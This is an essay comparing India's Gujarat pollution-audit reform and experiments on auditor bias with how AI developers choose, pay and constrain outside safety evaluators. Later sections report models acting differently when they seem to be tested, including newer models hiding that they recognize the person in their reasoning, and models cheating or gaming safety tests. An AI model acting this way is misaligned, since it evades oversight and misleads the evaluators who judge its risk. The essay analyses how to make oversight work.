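Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old rules, where auditors did not expect anyone to check. For airborne particles, such as soot and dust, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. Of the colleges' readings, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Auditors had apparently chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

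Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. It did not end false reporting, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings at reformed factories still fell in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself to test whether the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a factory under the reformed rules. This is close to a counterfactual test, because it compares the same auditor under different incentives.

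About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

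The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They cut pollution most because the regulator was most likely to act on an honest report about them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or had its power cut off more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

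### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every reformed factory received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still get more clients, even if someone checked a few readings. And a randomly assigned auditor would still have little reason to take samples if the fee did not cover their cost.

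Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and the timing provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, but at the start of that year it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. Actual pollution probably did not jump, so the auditors had presumably become more honest. However, the researchers did not randomize the pay change, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the jump.

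Tentative evidence suggests that the checks mattered too. Audit firms reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after the colleges had recently checked one of the firm's clients in that group.

The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Bias that survives a flat fee

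Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since an auditor who takes no measurement can hardly believe the result. The reform may be weaker evidence about auditors who do the work honestly and still come to share their client's view. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether this happens.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms reviewed five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that a possible investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The groups' own valuations also differed, but that difference could have been due to chance.

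The effect is modest, but the auditors had no real client and had good reason to be careful. They had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

A second experiment used real money. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their side, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their figure was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. By then, a biased estimate could only cost them money, but sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

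The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. These effects add up to about $1 million, but the two groups' estimates differed by $7.8 million. An auditor who honestly tried to correct for such a bias would correct far too little.

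Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more when their side got a better price, and some could hope for future business from their client. Moore and colleagues found no clear difference in bias between these groups, but each had fewer than 20 agents, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Even agents with a flat fee leaned towards their client's side.

Paying an auditor from a common pool may therefore not be enough if the auditor still thinks of the company as a client. The comparison is imperfect, because these agents were supposed to help one side and an auditor is not. The agents had also read their client's own valuation first, though this did not fully explain the bias.

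### Who reviews AI developers

Outside review of AI companies has grown quickly since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the first such evaluator for its own models: Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to the people involved.

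Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it, much as audited companies chose and paid their auditors under the old system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. There are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so nobody has a standard for checking Accenture's work.

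Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. That money should pay for much more thorough work than an underfunded auditor could do, but it also gives Accenture a lot to lose if Anthropic ends the partnership.

Accenture does have a reputation to protect with its other clients. Duflo and colleagues think reputation can keep auditors more honest in markets with a few large firms, but they doubt that it is enough. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

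OpenAI has also chosen its own reviewers. On November 16, it signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and the AI safety company Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners. But the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

In an earlier form of outside review, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and criticized them publicly, although Anthropic decided what METR could see. METR said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but had accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore had less to lose financially by disagreeing than a paid auditor would, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to see nonpublic information.

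### Who may publish the findings

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters cites two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

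The companies were worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal to protect those secrets was for company employees to watch the evaluators as they worked, but this could make employees less willing to speak frankly to an evaluator. Another was to stop evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once, but this could make an evaluator more dependent on a single company, especially if that company also chose and paid the evaluator.

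*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

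The talks were also changing quickly. Both companies reportedly still wanted strict control as late as October 5, but one of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for approving new firms' reports, because an evaluator who does not know a model well could publish a serious mistake. But a new firm also has no record of publishing findings that Anthropic disliked, so if Anthropic has to approve its reports, readers cannot tell whether a favorable one reflects the evaluator's judgment or Anthropic's.

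Even experienced evaluators may have to accept redactions. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Krywko quotes two critics of this proposal in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

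Chiodo's position is too strict if it rules out all redactions, since an unredacted report could reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. Cases are harder when a trade secret is also evidence of risk, which according to Reuters has led to disputes between evaluators and companies. A description of how a company trains its models, for example, could help a competitor and also explain why the models cheat.

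A company that cuts a detail from an unfavorable audit report could sincerely believe that it is only protecting a secret. The test is whether it would have cut the same detail from a favorable report. Readers of the published version cannot tell, and a note saying that the cuts were large does not help much. An outside referee with access to the full reports could compare the cuts in favorable and unfavorable ones.

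### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

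The three dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

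Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to METR can still break a rule about what to share or how. Outsiders can't easily judge the case, since the messages that would settle it probably contain the information OpenAI wants to protect. They could judge it better if they knew how OpenAI has treated employees who mishandled equally sensitive information in cases that didn't involve an outside evaluator. If it only warned those employees, the contact with METR probably influenced its decision.

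OpenAI's agreement with METR five weeks later is some evidence that the company was not trying to end such contact altogether. But an embedded evaluator learns much of what matters from employees, who may now be more careful about what they say, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

### The White House accord and California's law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, was released on September 29, 2026. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

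| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

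These commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so auditors may not have a finished standard to apply at first.

Each company hires its own auditor. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI systems. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might hire the firm that helped design the controls under review.

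Desai recommends minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of audits. These would strengthen the accord, but none of them changes who chooses or pays the auditor. Gujarat's old system already had strict qualifications, regular recertification and penalties for false reports, and auditors still passed factories that were over the limit. Of Desai's four recommendations, independent quality checks are the closest to something in the reform that worked.

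The accord also leaves much of the response to the companies. Each company's internal teams are supposed to deal with the risks an auditor finds, and a committee of its own board oversees those teams. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories that cut their pollution were the ones most likely to face that penalty.

California relies more on government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The law lets AI companies design their own ways of managing risk, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind their approaches. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their safeguards work.

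SB 53, as passed in 2025, does not require a company to hire an outside auditor, so it does not settle who should choose or pay one. Government officials have an advantage because the company neither picks them nor pays their salaries, but they can verify only what they have the information and skill to examine. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

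### Whether outsiders can know enough

An independent evaluator who sees very little can find fewer problems than the people who did the work, as in the earlier example of a flawed safety report. This was less of a problem for Gujarat's reform, because a visiting auditor with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions in a day.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because the company may already have used it internally for months. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo is working to become an embedded evaluator and would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but readers can assess the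 argument without trusting Apollo.

Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need access to people. But Chiodo worries that auditors who share an office and go to staff drinks with employees will come to see them as friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Moore and colleagues tested a mild version of this concern in a third experiment. Some agents never met their clients, some sat next to them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Agents who never met their clients favored them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. A few minutes of conversation is also very different from months in the same office, so the experiment neither confirms the concern nor gives much reason to dismiss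 it.

Rotating evaluators would limit friendships with company staff but waste much of what the evaluators had learned about the company. For complex work such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. An outside body could likewise choose an AI company's evaluator for a fixed term, perhaps two or three years, that the company could not cut short. The evaluator would have time to learn how the company works without needing its approval to stay.

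### What a repeat measurement would be for AI

The repeat measurement may be the hardest part of Gujarat's reform to copy. The colleges could catch a false reading because they and the auditors agreed on how to measure pollution. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies do not usually make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. When they report good scores on safety tests, it is hard to know whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests.

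If two evaluators disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, nobody will be able to measure later which of them was right, at least not in time to be useful. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore be difficult, and might reward them for agreeing with whoever checked their work.

Evaluators also make many narrower claims that someone could check. They might report that a company's monitoring covers all of its coding agents, or that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks. A second team, chosen by someone other than the company, could recheck a random fifth of these claims without announcing which ones. This would make careless or slanted work more likely to be discovered, though it would not measure the overall risk.

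Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently when tested. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models changed their behavior depending on who they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko. The models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones did not, which makes the behavior harder to notice.

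Gujarat had a similar problem, because factories knew in advance when auditors would visit and could run cleaner on those days. The colleges visited unannounced. Chiodo likewise wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not appear to be under observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they occur. An evaluator would probably need both samples of real use and tests designed to provoke rare failures.

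There may also be too few qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. Most people with that knowledge presumably work for AI companies, have worked for them or might want to.

### Auditors have interests too

Changing who pays an auditor does not remove every interest the auditor has. Desai criticizes the accord for lacking standards, and Schellman, as her article discloses, sells accredited audits of the kind that stricter standards would favor. Her interest matters little for her claims about the accord, which readers can check against its text, but it matters more for her view that accreditation helps to show an auditor's competence and impartiality, which is harder to check.

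People also move between these organizations. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither shows that the advice was biased. But people who hope to work for an AI company may be reluctant to offend one, even if none is paying them yet.

Some evaluators may instead be biased toward finding danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI a serious danger, and an evaluator who already believes this might read an ambiguous result as alarming. It would be hard to tell whether a wish or a prior belief led to that reading, as with the employees who own shares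 in their company.

Companies could use this concern as a reason to choose evaluators who are less worried, which would replace one bias with another. Randomly assigning evaluators from a pool with different views would prevent companies and their critics from picking evaluators who share their own. A second team repeating the checks can also find exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones.
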